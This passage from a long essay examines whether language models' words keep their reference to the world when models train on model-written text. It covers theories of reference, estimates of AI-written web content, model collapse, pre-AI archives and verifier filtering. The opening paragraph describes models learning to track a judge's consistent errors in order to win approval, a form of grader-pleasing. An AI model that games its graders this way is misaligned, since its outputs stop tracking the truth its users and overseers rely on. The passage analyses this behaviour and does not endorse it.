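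Suppose a judge rates 1,000 answers about elms and gets 950 of the ratings right. A model whose internal states track elms perfectly would win approval 950 times, while one whose states track the judge perfectly would win it every time, so training would favour tracking the judge if the model could learn to. If the 50 mistakes come from a fixed belief, such as that every elm is tall, the model can learn that belief. If they are random slips, nothing in the answers predicts them, and the best way to win approval is to be right about elms. A judge's consistent errors are therefore a bigger threat to reference than the same number of random ones. There is evidence that models do learn to please their graders.

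### Thermometers and borrowed reference

Some critics think that no link of this kind could amount to meaning. When Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised their paper on a philosophy blog, one reader objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes change nothing in principle. Another pointed out that engineers tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller to guide successful behaviour, much as developers tune a model. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) discusses a related objection from Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hold that basic minds can be directed at objects without representing them.

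The comparison with a thermometer only partly works as an objection, because Coelho Mollo and Millière never claimed that models understand anything. But the controller seems to meet both of their conditions, or come close, which suggests that the conditions are easy to meet. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes a fuel gauge, which physically tracks the fuel in a tank, from symbolic representation in language, which depends on agents. For Leighton, whether a model's outputs have the symbolic kind depends on the philosophical framework. It may be enough that agents use the outputs, or the outputs may also need intentions, causal links or functions. Someone who doubts that gauges mean anything can still prefer one connected to the tank, and it is useful to know whether a model has such a connection even if it falls short of reference.

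Rhee takes a middle position in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, arguing that any reference models have is derivative. People deal with things, their dealings leave patterns in language, and training turns those patterns into stable relations between numbers. Rhee also objects to picturing reference as a hook from one word to one object. People judge what others refer to by whether they can distinguish cases, accept corrections, explain how things are related and return to the same topic later. Rhee calls the set of these connections a referential profile. A model has part of a profile for "Paris" if it can distinguish the city in France from the one in Texas, and research on models' internals gives indirect evidence that they have such profiles.

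Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a model is linked to the world through people, but they deny that this makes its meaning any less intrinsic, since much of what people know about uranium also came from others. The disagreement matters little for a loop of models, because on both accounts the link has to start with someone or something outside the loop. Rhee's profiles add a complication, because a model can lose part of a word's profile and still seem to use the word correctly. For example, it could still tell elms from oaks after it had lost the difference between one species of elm and another.

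### Four questions

These theories suggest what to find out about an outside signal before relying on it. They can't supply a single test for reference, because they differ on what reference is.

**Origin** is the path by which the thing affects the signal, including how many language models are on that path. It matters on Kripke's account because a name needs a chain back to its bearer, on Evans's because a false detail may come from a different source, and also for the information condition. A person who approves an answer after examining a tree gives a signal with a shorter path than a language model that approves the same answer after reading other models' text, even if both give the same score.

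**Sensitivity** is whether the signal would differ if the thing differed. This comes from Dretske's side of the account, and it can be put as a number. For a signal that accepts or rejects claims, let

d = P(accept | true) − P(accept | false)

If a botanist accepts 95% of true claims about elms and 15% of false ones, the difference, d, is 0.8. A judge who accepts 90% of all fluent claims, true or false, has a d of zero, so the approvals carry no information about elms. Suppose a second judge sees only the botanist's verdict, not the claim or the tree, and is 0.8 more likely to accept when the botanist accepted. The two differences multiply to give 0.64, and five such steps give about 0.33. Longer paths therefore tend to make a signal less sensitive, but a short path doesn't guarantee sensitivity, because someone standing under an elm can still mistake it for a beech.

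The question of **selection** is whether training keeps internal states because of the signal. A retrieved document may be accurate and recent, but adding it to the input doesn't change the model's parameters. A reward does change them, though possibly for the wrong reason, as when judges prefer confident answers regardless of content. It therefore helps to ask what a state would have to track to earn the reward, and when that differs from the thing in the world it is supposed to represent. Selection is central to Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, but on Mandelkern and Linzen's, a word's history of use might be enough to tie it to the world without selection.

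**Coverage** is the range of words the signal affects. An excellent check on arithmetic may have no effect on how the model uses the names of trees. Because the selection condition applies to each domain separately, success with one kind of word is weak evidence of success with another.

### Three test words and ordinary text

Three expressions make it easier to compare signals. "Elm" names a kind of tree with many living examples, which experts can identify by examining them. "Prime number" names something nobody can see or touch, but anyone who knows the definition can check a case by calculation. The name of a storm that formed in 2026 refers to a single event that soon ended. The storm is too recent to appear in older archives, and people can now study it only through records.

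Ordinary human-written text is the baseline, and its origin is good for elms, prime numbers and the storm. The path from elms to the text runs through people who examined them, and often through writers who copied from one another, but not through language models. Prime numbers don't cause anything, so they have a path only in the loose sense that someone worked out a result and published it, and readers can work it out again. Information about the storm came from satellites, aircraft and weather stations, and then from forecasters and reporters. Weather-prediction programs are often on that path too, but they start from measurements, while a language model without other inputs starts from text.

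Sensitivity varies more. If elm leaves had been different, a botanist's description of them would have been too, but a gardening page that repeats an old belief might have stayed the same. Text also goes out of date. A book from 1960 may describe English hedgerows full of elms that disease has since killed. Writers sometimes list 91 as a prime, but a reader can find that it is 7 times 13. Text written before the storm formed has no sensitivity to where it went, while reports from the days when it struck can be very sensitive, at least in places where someone recorded it.

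Selection is the weakest point. Pre-training on human-written text strengthens whatever helps to predict the words, and for "elm" it is doubtful that this involves more than tracking how people write about elms. The case is stronger for "prime number", because strict rules govern the text, and a model that has to continue many different lists of primes may do better by testing for divisors than by memorising the lists. The case is weakest for the storm, because there are only a few facts to learn about it and the model can easily memorise the sentences that report them.

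Ordinary text is hard to beat for coverage because it includes nearly every word that people write, even the storm's name once the first reports appear. Model-written text covers much the same words and can read just as well, but at least one model comes between the world and the text. A later model trained on that text cannot easily separate the sentences that still depend on the elm from those that don't.

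## Measuring model-written text and what retraining on it does

Most model-written text carries no label, so researchers estimate how much there is using detectors, programs that look for patterns of wording more common in models' writing than in people's. Recent estimates of the model-written share of English-language text on the web range from a tenth to about a half. They differ mostly because the researchers counted different things.

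### How much of the web models have written

Pew Research Center randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2021 to July 2026. It ran each page through Open Pangram, a detector that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-written), and counted pages that scored at least 0.2. In July 2026, 10% of pages met that threshold. But a snapshot includes many pages written before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Among pages published since then, the share was 35%. That figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset. In the 2026 samples, Pew found signs of AI authorship on about 10% of .com pages but only about 1% of pages on .edu and .gov domains, which belong mostly to American universities and government bodies.

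The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from 2021, when hardly anyone was publishing model-written text, so nearly all of these must be human-written pages flagged by mistake. Errors of this size barely affect the overall figure of 10%, but they matter where model-written text is rare. On .edu domains, the detector flagged 0.6% of pages in early 2021 and 1.0% in early 2026, so much of the 2026 figure may be error.

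Detectors also miss some model-written pages. Suppose a detector flags a fraction q of all pages, catches a fraction s of the model-written ones, and wrongly flags a fraction f of the human-written ones. If the true share of model-written pages is p, then

q = s·p + f·(1 − p), which gives p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found that the detector Open Pangram caught 72% of the model-written texts in a standard English test set. If a detector with that catch rate flagged 10% of all texts in a collection, including 1% of the human-written ones, the true share of model-written text would be about 13%.

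Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages in all languages. They estimate that in August 2026, models had generated or edited text on 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages. The English-only figure is three times what Pew found with the same detector a month earlier. The calculation above suggests that missed pages can't explain much of this gap. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login pages, and weighted their sample differently. They also chose their own cut-off for the detector's score, which was probably looser than Pew's, since it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. They estimate a share of about 6% on .edu and .gov domains. Like Pew, they find far less model-written text there than on .com, but the two estimates of the amount differ.

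*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) counted only new pages, sampled by the month in which the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages, first recorded them. By mid-2025, Pangram's commercial detector classified about 35% of new English-language pages as generated or assisted by AI. Graphite, a marketing firm, reports the highest figure in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. It ran three detectors on 55,400 articles and lists published between January 2020 and March 2026. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, models were writing 36% of new articles, and the share has stayed at about half since early 2025. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the articles from before ChatGPT. Graphite did not test the detectors on drafts written by a model and then edited by a person.

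Graphite's figure is probably the highest because companies generate articles in bulk, more than other kinds of page, to attract search traffic. Its plateau is compatible with Visokay and colleagues' finding that models' share of all pages is still rising by about 8 percentage points a year. Even if models' share of new pages stays constant, their share of all pages will keep rising towards it as old pages disappear.

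Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web became less accurate as models wrote more of it. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people searched for evidence for or against them. The share of claims they refuted was no higher in months with more model-written text (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27). A modest effect is still possible, because with only 33 monthly samples a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The team did find a loss of variety, as pages that the detector attributed to models were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were.

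### From the web to a training corpus

None of these figures is the share of model-written text in a training corpus, because developers filter the pages they take from a crawl, which can change the share a great deal. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. In the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union's site, 11.6% of pages were model-written, compared with 27.5% in the bottom group of small businesses and personal sites. A developer who prefers well-linked sites will therefore collect less model-written text. Developers can also reuse older snapshots, which contain hardly any. But they also add synthetic text of their own that no crawl contains. Some paywalled sites, where people presumably write the articles, block Common Crawl, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*.

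The human-written part of the corpus is changing too, because people pick up models' wording. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites an estimate by Kobak and colleagues that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. It also cites a preprint by Yakura and colleagues reporting that words typical of models have become more frequent in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release, and that people adopt a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure. *Technohybridism* distinguishes this social loop from retraining. The loop would continue even if developers stopped training on model-written text, and it helps determine what future corpora will contain.

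This makes model-written text harder to measure, because a detector may flag someone who has come to write like a chatbot, and error rates from before 2022 would not show the problem. It matters less for keeping words tied to the world. If a botanist learned the word "intricate" from a chatbot and uses it to describe an elm leaf she has just examined, her description still contains information from the elm.

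### Why rare words disappear first

Model collapse starts with words that are rare in the corpus. Suppose a name makes up 1 in every 1,000 words of some original text. Real names are much rarer, but this keeps the arithmetic simple. A model learns the frequency of each word and samples 1,000 words at those frequencies. The probability that the name is not among them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A second model learns only from those 1,000 words and writes 1,000 more for a third, and so on. If the name is missing from any round, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it.

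The name could also appear twice in the first round, in which case the second model will use it twice as often as the original text did. Averaged over many such loops, its frequency stays at 1 in 1,000, but the probability that it has vanished rises to 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. In the loops where it survives ten rounds, it is on average about six times too common. Frequent words practically never vanish this way. A word that makes up 1 in 20 of the total has a less than 1 in 10²² chance of being absent from a round.

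Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 words in every round come from the original source. The probability that a lost name returns is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10%, in each round and 63% within ten rounds. This only works if the 100 words are newly selected each round. If developers reused the same 100 words and the name wasn't among them, it would stay lost.

Real models also lose rare words for reasons other than chance. People often run models at a low temperature, which makes likely words even likelier. This setting raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.8, a word that was 50 times as likely as the name becomes 133 times as likely. If this made models stop using the name altogether, the 10% of original text would still keep it in the corpus, but only at 1 in 10,000 words. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*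 (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists two sources of error besides limited sample size: a model may be unable to represent some patterns in the text, and training may not find the best version of the model.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a preprint in 2023 and a paper in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text from the one before. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the preprint, perplexity on real text (the exponential of a model's average error per token) rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. Later models mostly wrote text to which the first model would have given high probability, but they also began to produce some that it would never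 have written. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, ran a similar loop with GPT-2, another small model, and found that its word frequencies moved further from those of human text over successive rounds.

In both loops, each model's output replaced the previous training text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) instead kept all the earlier data and added new model output to it, and the damage stayed within a fixed limit however many rounds there were.

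Suppose a botanist measures 100 elms from a population whose heights have a standard deviation of 5 metres. The sample average will typically be wrong by 5/√100, or 0.5 metres. A model learns the sample's average and spread, then generates 100 heights for the next model to learn from. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds another random error of the same size. The mean squared error after t rounds is 0.25 × t, so after 100 rounds the average is typically wrong by 5 metres. By then the spread has typically shrunk to about 3 metres, so the models describe elms as more alike than they are.

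If the batches accumulate, the newest batch in round t makes up only 1/t of the data. Its random error therefore shifts the overall average by only 1/t as much, and the mean squared error is at most

0.25 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, so the typical error never exceeds 0.64 metres. The error also never disappears, because nobody has measured more trees.

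Schaeffer and colleagues argue that replacement is unrealistic because developers keep their old data when they train a new model. For this reason, they consider most of the catastrophic predictions avoidable.

### How much human text is enough

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied what happens when real data keep arriving. In their model, data accumulate as in the elm example, but each new batch mixes real measurements with generated ones, and the procedure that learns from them cannot tell which is which. They proved that the estimates converge on the truth exactly when the following product, added up over all rounds, grows without limit:

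(real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all the data)

With batches of equal size, the second factor is about 1/t. If 10% of every batch is real, the total is about 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the error eventually disappears. Even 1% would be enough. But if the real share fell in proportion to 1/t, the total would be finite and some error would remain permanently.

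The share of real data still affects how quickly the error shrinks. The error shrinks at the best possible rate as long as models generate less than half of each batch, and more slowly above half. If models generate 90% of each batch, halving the mean squared error takes about 32 times as much data, instead of twice as much. Graphite's estimate of the model-written share of new articles is close to half. But Turgeman and Tirer's proof concerns measurements that follow a bell curve, which are much simpler than language, so developers can't treat half as a safe limit for text.

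Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, come closer to the case of the rare name. They treat a model as a list of probabilities, one for each possible output, and ask how far this list moves from the human one. Earlier work measured this with ordinary Euclidean distance, which is misleading when there are many possible outputs. Suppose there are 10,000, and one model spreads its probability evenly over the first 5,000 while another spreads it over the rest. The two have nothing in common, but the Euclidean distance between them is only 0.02. Marchi and colleagues use the Fisher-Rao distance instead:

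d(p, q) = arccos(Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ))

For any two models that share no outputs, this distance is π/2, the largest possible value, no matter how many outputs there are.

Using this measure, they derive a ratio of human to model-written data that guarantees stability. The ratio rises steeply as the rarest output becomes less probable. They conclude that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, but their theorem gives a sufficient amount, which may be far more than developers need. If the rarest output has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the temperature is 1, the theorem requires more than two million human items for every model-written one. Yet under the same equations, any steady supply of human data eventually returns the model to the human distribution if training is free of error.

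On the web, models also learn from one another. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, study networks in which each model trains on whatever its sources have just produced. Some sources, such as real data, never change. They define a model as collapsing if its error becomes much larger than it would have been with the same amount of real data. For linear regression and a broad class of similar methods, they prove that whether a model collapses depends on who learns from whom. Suppose model A trains on botanists' text and model B trains only on its own output, a clear case of circular deference. Model C, which trains on A's output, will not collapse. Model D, which trains on botanists' text and B's output, will collapse because of B.

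### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is partly because they define "collapse" differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, the loss of rare data, and the appearance of invented data. For example, Alemohammad and colleagues found that an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round of training on generated images and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that the same graph showed no collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

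*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes defining collapse by what happens in a single sequence of training rounds, not by the average over many, because developers usually run only one. A rare name is a good argument for this definition, because it disappears from most sequences even though its average frequency across them never changes.

Xie and Hu are more pessimistic than Schaeffer and colleagues. They write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, which researchers generally consider irreversible. It is irreversible in a closed loop, where a lost name can't return. But if new human text keeps arriving, the name can come back, and in Turgeman and Tirer's model the error shrinks to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues do take seriously the loss of rare data, which is the definition of collapse that matters most for names.

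### Vanished words and surviving ones

Suppose the name "wych elm" disappears from models' output but "elm" survives. Models can no longer mention wych elms by name, but their word "elm" still covers those trees, and what they write about elms may be as true as before. On the chain view, a surviving word refers to the same thing whether it has become rarer or six times too common. Counting the distinct words in a model's output therefore shows what the model has stopped mentioning by name, but not whether the remaining words still refer to the same things. A vanished name can recover its old reference if developers add human text that contains it.

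Invented data threaten the surviving words more than lost data do, at least on Evans's account. If true details about elms were lost at random, elms would still be the source of whatever remained, but a steady supply of invented details could replace elms as the dominant source. The OPT-125m experiment produced some invented text, but perplexity does not show which words that text was about or where its details came from.

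The word "elm" is common enough that chance alone is unlikely to remove it from a large corpus. A particular prime number, such as 7,919, could easily disappear from it, but a model that can test for divisors could find the number again. The name of a storm that formed in 2026 is more vulnerable, because it may appear in only a few reports and no model could work it out from other text.

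## Keeping text written before language models

A detector can only estimate whether a model wrote a page, but a reliable date can settle the question. A description of elms written in 1950, for example, cannot have come from a chatbot. An archive, here meaning a collection of text from before language models were in common use, therefore excludes both model-written text and wording that people have since picked up from models. Developers who keep the archive in every later training run also limit model collapse.

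People often compare text written before language models to low-background steel. Steelmaking uses a lot of air, and after the first nuclear explosions in 1945 the air carried traces of radioactive material into the metal. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel, often from sunken ships. According to *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (2025), the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald made the comparison with training data on 5 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT came out. John Graham-Cumming, a board member of the internet company Cloudflare, used it in *Low-background Steel* (2025) to describe a list of sources without AI-generated content, including a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022. Some language models were already in use by then, but they had written hardly any of the text on the web.

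Wordfreq, a database of how often people use each word in more than 40 languages, is no longer updated and has become an archive of usage up to 2021. It drew on Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, websites, Twitter and Reddit, according to 404 Media's *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down*. Its creator, Robyn Speer, explains in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* that the web now contains so much model-written text that word counts no longer show how people write. For example, ChatGPT used "delve" so often that the word became about ten times as frequent overall. Speer also mentions that Twitter and Reddit no longer offer their data freely, and that the project could help companies that build generative AI.

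### Establishing when a text was written

The date a catalogue gives for a document can be wrong. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes in detail how to check it. Kocur collected about 3.1 billion words of Polish dated 1800 to 1918, mostly newspapers and magazines from the Internet Archive, and searched them for signs of later writing, such as the words "hitler" and "gestapo" or an ISBN.

Many plausible signs of later writing turned out to be unreliable. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press in 1914, and activists were already writing about a Polish people's republic in 1905, decades before the communist state of that name. One old encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because scanning software had misread 1289. Another text could mention 1968 because a loan from 1908 ran until then.

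Kocur therefore excluded a document outright only for strong signs such as "gestapo". Weaker signs, such as "internet" or a web address, counted only if the spelling was also modern. Polish print gradually replaced the ending -cya with -cja, and Kocur treated the spelling as modern only if at least half of these endings were -cja.

A modern edition that avoids modern words would pass all these checks. Kocur traced the sources of 3,978 of the documents and found 13 scans from collections of modern books still in copyright, none of which had been caught using the catalogue's date field. Translations also got through, because the online library that supplied the literary works classified them by the period of the original. After training, Kocur found that at least 90 documents from this library were later text, including 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. They made up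 0.04% of the corpus, and the true share of later text from that library could be as high as 0.38%. The same mistake could let a language model's new translation of an old novel into an archive that is supposed to end in 2021.

Old books can also contain new text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, warn about introductions and footnotes that later editors added. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from their scans. They mention another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that still writes "Digitized by Google". For web pages, a saved copy is better evidence of when the text was written than a date printed on the page, because the owner may have rewritten the text since that date.

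### Duplicates and the share of each training run

If an archive contains three scans of the same newspaper, training counts its mistakes three times. To find duplicates, Kocur treated each document as the set of all its five-word sequences. The similarity of two documents with sets A and B is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing every pair among 298,102 documents would take more than 44 billion comparisons. Instead, a program computes 64 short fingerprints for each document, in such a way that any given fingerprint matches between two documents with probability J. It then arranges the fingerprints in eight groups of eight, and compares two documents only if they match on a whole group. The probability that this happens is

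P = 1 − (1 − J⁸)⁸

This is 0.99 for documents with a similarity of 0.9, 0.77 at 0.8, and 0.03 at 0.5. Kocur removed 418 documents this way, about 0.2% of the text.

The method fails to match a clean transcription with a poor scan of the same book. If the scanning software gets one word in ten wrong, it reproduces a five-word sequence correctly with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The similarity of the two versions is then about 0.42, and the program has less than a 1% chance of comparing them.

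Developers must then decide how much of the archive to use in each training run. Levine and colleagues' corpus of 260 billion tokens from before 1931 would fill about 4% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the first stage of Olmo 3. Using it four times would raise the share to about 18%, but repetition gives diminishing returns. Luo and colleagues trained on their own corpus about 2.6 times, and Kocur found that adding parameters improved the Polish models about twice as much as a second pass over the data. Older web crawls are much larger, so a developer who only needs text from before 2022 can use more of it without repetition. There is little direct evidence on the best share, and Luo and colleagues did not test different mixtures.

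### Leaks in models trained on old text

An archive of 260 billion tokens is too large for anyone to read, but researchers can check it for text that is too recent by training a model on it and asking the model about later events. They have mostly done this with very early cutoffs, where later facts are easy to recognise. A stray page from 2024 would be harder to notice in an archive that ends in 2021.

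Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on their pre-1931 corpus of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions, after using a program to remove documents with anachronistic phrases. Yet when they asked who was president of the United States in 1936, a version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three of his laws, two with the wrong dates. Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so the name alone might have been a guess, but the laws could not have been. The 13-billion-parameter version also produced details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

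Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of them from Institutional Books, a collection of digitised books from Harvard Library. They asked several models about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines and graded the answers by two standards. The lenient standard accepted an answer if it added some correct detail that wasn't in the question. The strict standard also required the right year.

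| Model and cutoff | Earlier events recalled (strict / lenient) | Later events recalled (strict / lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| talkie, 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |

A leak shows up in these tiny leakage rates only if the model can recall it. If later events in the corpus were as easy to recall as earlier ones, dividing the lenient rate for later events by the rate for earlier ones would give the share of later events that the corpus covers. That share is about 3% for TypewriterLM and 1.7% for talkie, so TypewriterLM may have the less clean corpus despite its lower leakage rate. These estimates are rough because the leakage rates rest on only about seven and nine answers, some of which may be guesses. They could also be too low, since a corpus probably mentions a leaked event less often than a famous earlier one.

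Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to misdated texts. The model, or an earlier version of it, had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 from long-running series. The catalogue gave the year each series began, so a volume of the House of Representatives' journal that mentions the civil rights movement was treated as a text from 1789.

A less direct test measures how improbable descriptions of later events are under the model, in bits per byte of text. TypewriterLM's base version averages 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for events after it. This rise is evidence of a real cutoff, but an average can't rule out a few leaks. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes a finer check for models that forecast past events. It splits the model's explanation into single claims and establishes when each could first have been known.

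Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models that economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that instructing a modern model cannot fully remove its knowledge of later events. They report that models with a real cutoff reproduce a period's beliefs more reliably, but they give no leakage rates.

### How modern models get back in

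A model trained on an archive of text written before language models can still be influenced by modern models, because developers often use them in later stages of building it. Transcribing the archive also carries risks. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human ones, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription programs that use language models make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts into old pages.

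A model trained only to continue old text also needs further training before it can hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on questions and answers extracted from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score talkie's answers and trained talkie to produce more of what scored well. Talkie's average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A smaller version of talkie came out of this stage answering in listicles, a habit it is unlikely to have learned from the old texts. Finally, they trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

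If a state's content depends on why training kept it, this scoring matters more than one would think from the lists. The final adjustments favoured whatever Claude approved, so talkie's selection history now partly depends on a model that learned from the modern web. Levine and colleagues hope to use their own models trained on old text as judges in future.

Luo and colleagues kept modern models out of the answers. They took every answer from a passage in an old document, and a program rejected any answer with a number or content word that the passage did not contain. Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers. After training on these examples, TypewriterLM wrote questions for hundreds of thousands more, and a language model discarded the incoherent pairs. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, one version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, whose developer had used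 freely written answers from modern models. The restriction therefore seems to do little harm to the model's performance. Some modern influence remains, since modern models helped choose which pairs to keep.

Even that kind of filtering can let later facts through. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models with more recent cutoffs, for which gpt-5-nano screened the instruction examples and kept only "timeless" ones. The instructions given to gpt-5-nano count a sentence about the software React 18 as timeless because the fact will not go out of date. But React 18 came out in 2022, so the sentence would leak later information into any model with an earlier cutoff.

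### Old usage and permanent gaps

Old text, unlike the old steel used in detectors, becomes dated because the use of words changes. Wilkowski (2026) points out in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* that a model of the language before 1914 should define a computer as a person who does calculations. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM about nine words whose use changed during the nineteenth century. It described a coach as a horse-drawn vehicle but a train as carriages behind a locomotive, so it had learned a mixture of older and newer senses from its archive.

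Such a mixture is harmless if the model can tell from the context which sense is meant, as Stone and Stojnić argue it can for "racket". But on Evans's account the proportions matter, so a corpus dominated by text from before 1500 would shift the reference of "Madagascar" back towards the African mainland.

An archive also preserves its writers' mistakes and prejudices. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce antisemitic statements. Gaps can be harder to notice, because they depend on which texts survived and which libraries digitised. The Polish National Library has the best collection of newspapers from Kocur's period, but none of its text is in the corpus because the library's server blocked access in the summer of 2026. Scanning cannot recover what people never wrote down, but a gap like this can be filled later. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion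 tokens of historical text.

### Things that had no name yet

An archive can't contain a name given after its text was written, but a model trained on it might still refer to the named thing by description. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier concluded from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and calculated where to look. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Kripke uses this case to show that a description can fix what a name refers to before anyone has observed the thing. "The planet that disturbs Uranus" uses only words that existed in 1845, so a model trained on text from that year could produce it.

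The same method can fail without any sign in the text. Le Verrier later attributed an anomaly in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, which astronomers called Vulcan. No such planet exists, and in 1915 Einstein explained the anomaly with general relativity. "The planet that disturbs Mercury" refers to nothing, while "whatever disturbs Mercury" refers to something that nobody had thought of in 1846. A model with an archive from before 1911 could write both phrases, but would need new evidence or a better theory to find out which one refers to anything.

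Neptune is also a favourable case because it had already affected the archive. Its pull on Uranus altered the positions astronomers recorded, so their tables carried information about Neptune before anyone knew what it was. A storm that formed in 2026 had no effect on anything people wrote in 2021. The phrase "the first Atlantic storm of 2026" may still pick it out, as long as exactly one storm fits. The philosopher Keith Donnellan doubted that this is enough for thought about the thing itself. In an example from David Kaplan, people decide to call the first child born in the next century "Newman 1". Donnellan argued that they would still not know or believe anything about that child.

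### Elms, primes and the storm

For "elm", an archive's origin is excellent if its dates are right, because only people, and no language models, came between the trees and the text. The text is sensitive to elms as they were when it was written. An archive that ends in 1913 is as useful as ever for the shape of an elm leaf, but it has nothing about Dutch elm disease, which Dutch scientists first studied closely around 1920. The archive's coverage of trees is wide, but its selection is no better than that of ordinary text.

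The facts about prime numbers don't change, so an archive of any age can reflect them, though the meaning of "prime" has changed slightly. Derrick Norman Lehmer's 1914 list of primes begins with 1, which mathematicians no longer count as prime. Lists of primes survive selection as well as ordinary text does, but scanning and cleaning damage them badly. In Kocur's encyclopedia, the prime number 1289 was misread as 1989, which isn't prime. Kocur also deleted lines with too few alphabetic words, and those lines contained 52% of all the digits in the scanned text.

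An older archive fails on all four questions for the storm of 2026. It contains no report of the storm, so it would be the same if the storm had taken another path, and training on it can't strengthen a state in the model for having tracked the storm. If the storm's name appears in the archive, it probably belongs to an earlier storm, and training would tie the name to that one. Developers who want the model to use the name for the 2026 storm have to add text from 2026, some of which models will have written.

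## Filtering new text with an outside verifier

Developers who need text from 2026 can have a verifier check each piece before it enters the training corpus. They use the same method on text they generate deliberately. A model writes a batch, the verifier removes the pieces that fail, the developers retrain the model on the rest, and the retrained model writes the next batch. This loop leads to model collapse without a verifier, but a verifier can bring in outside information every round, even though models write all the text.

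### Good answers a model cannot pick out

Filtering can help only if some of the model's output is better than its usual answer. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small network to compute the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices, which an ordinary program can calculate exactly. The network's first answer was within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of the matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases. But the candidate the network rated most probable was that accurate in only 19.2% of cases, so the network's own probabilities didn't help to pick out the good answers.

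Verifiers also make mistakes, and Feng and colleagues calculated how many a loop can tolerate when the answers are yes or no. Suppose a fraction p of the model's answers are wrong, and the verifier accepts a fraction φ of the correct answers and a fraction ψ of the wrong ones. Correct answers then outnumber wrong ones among those accepted as long as

p < φ / (φ + ψ)

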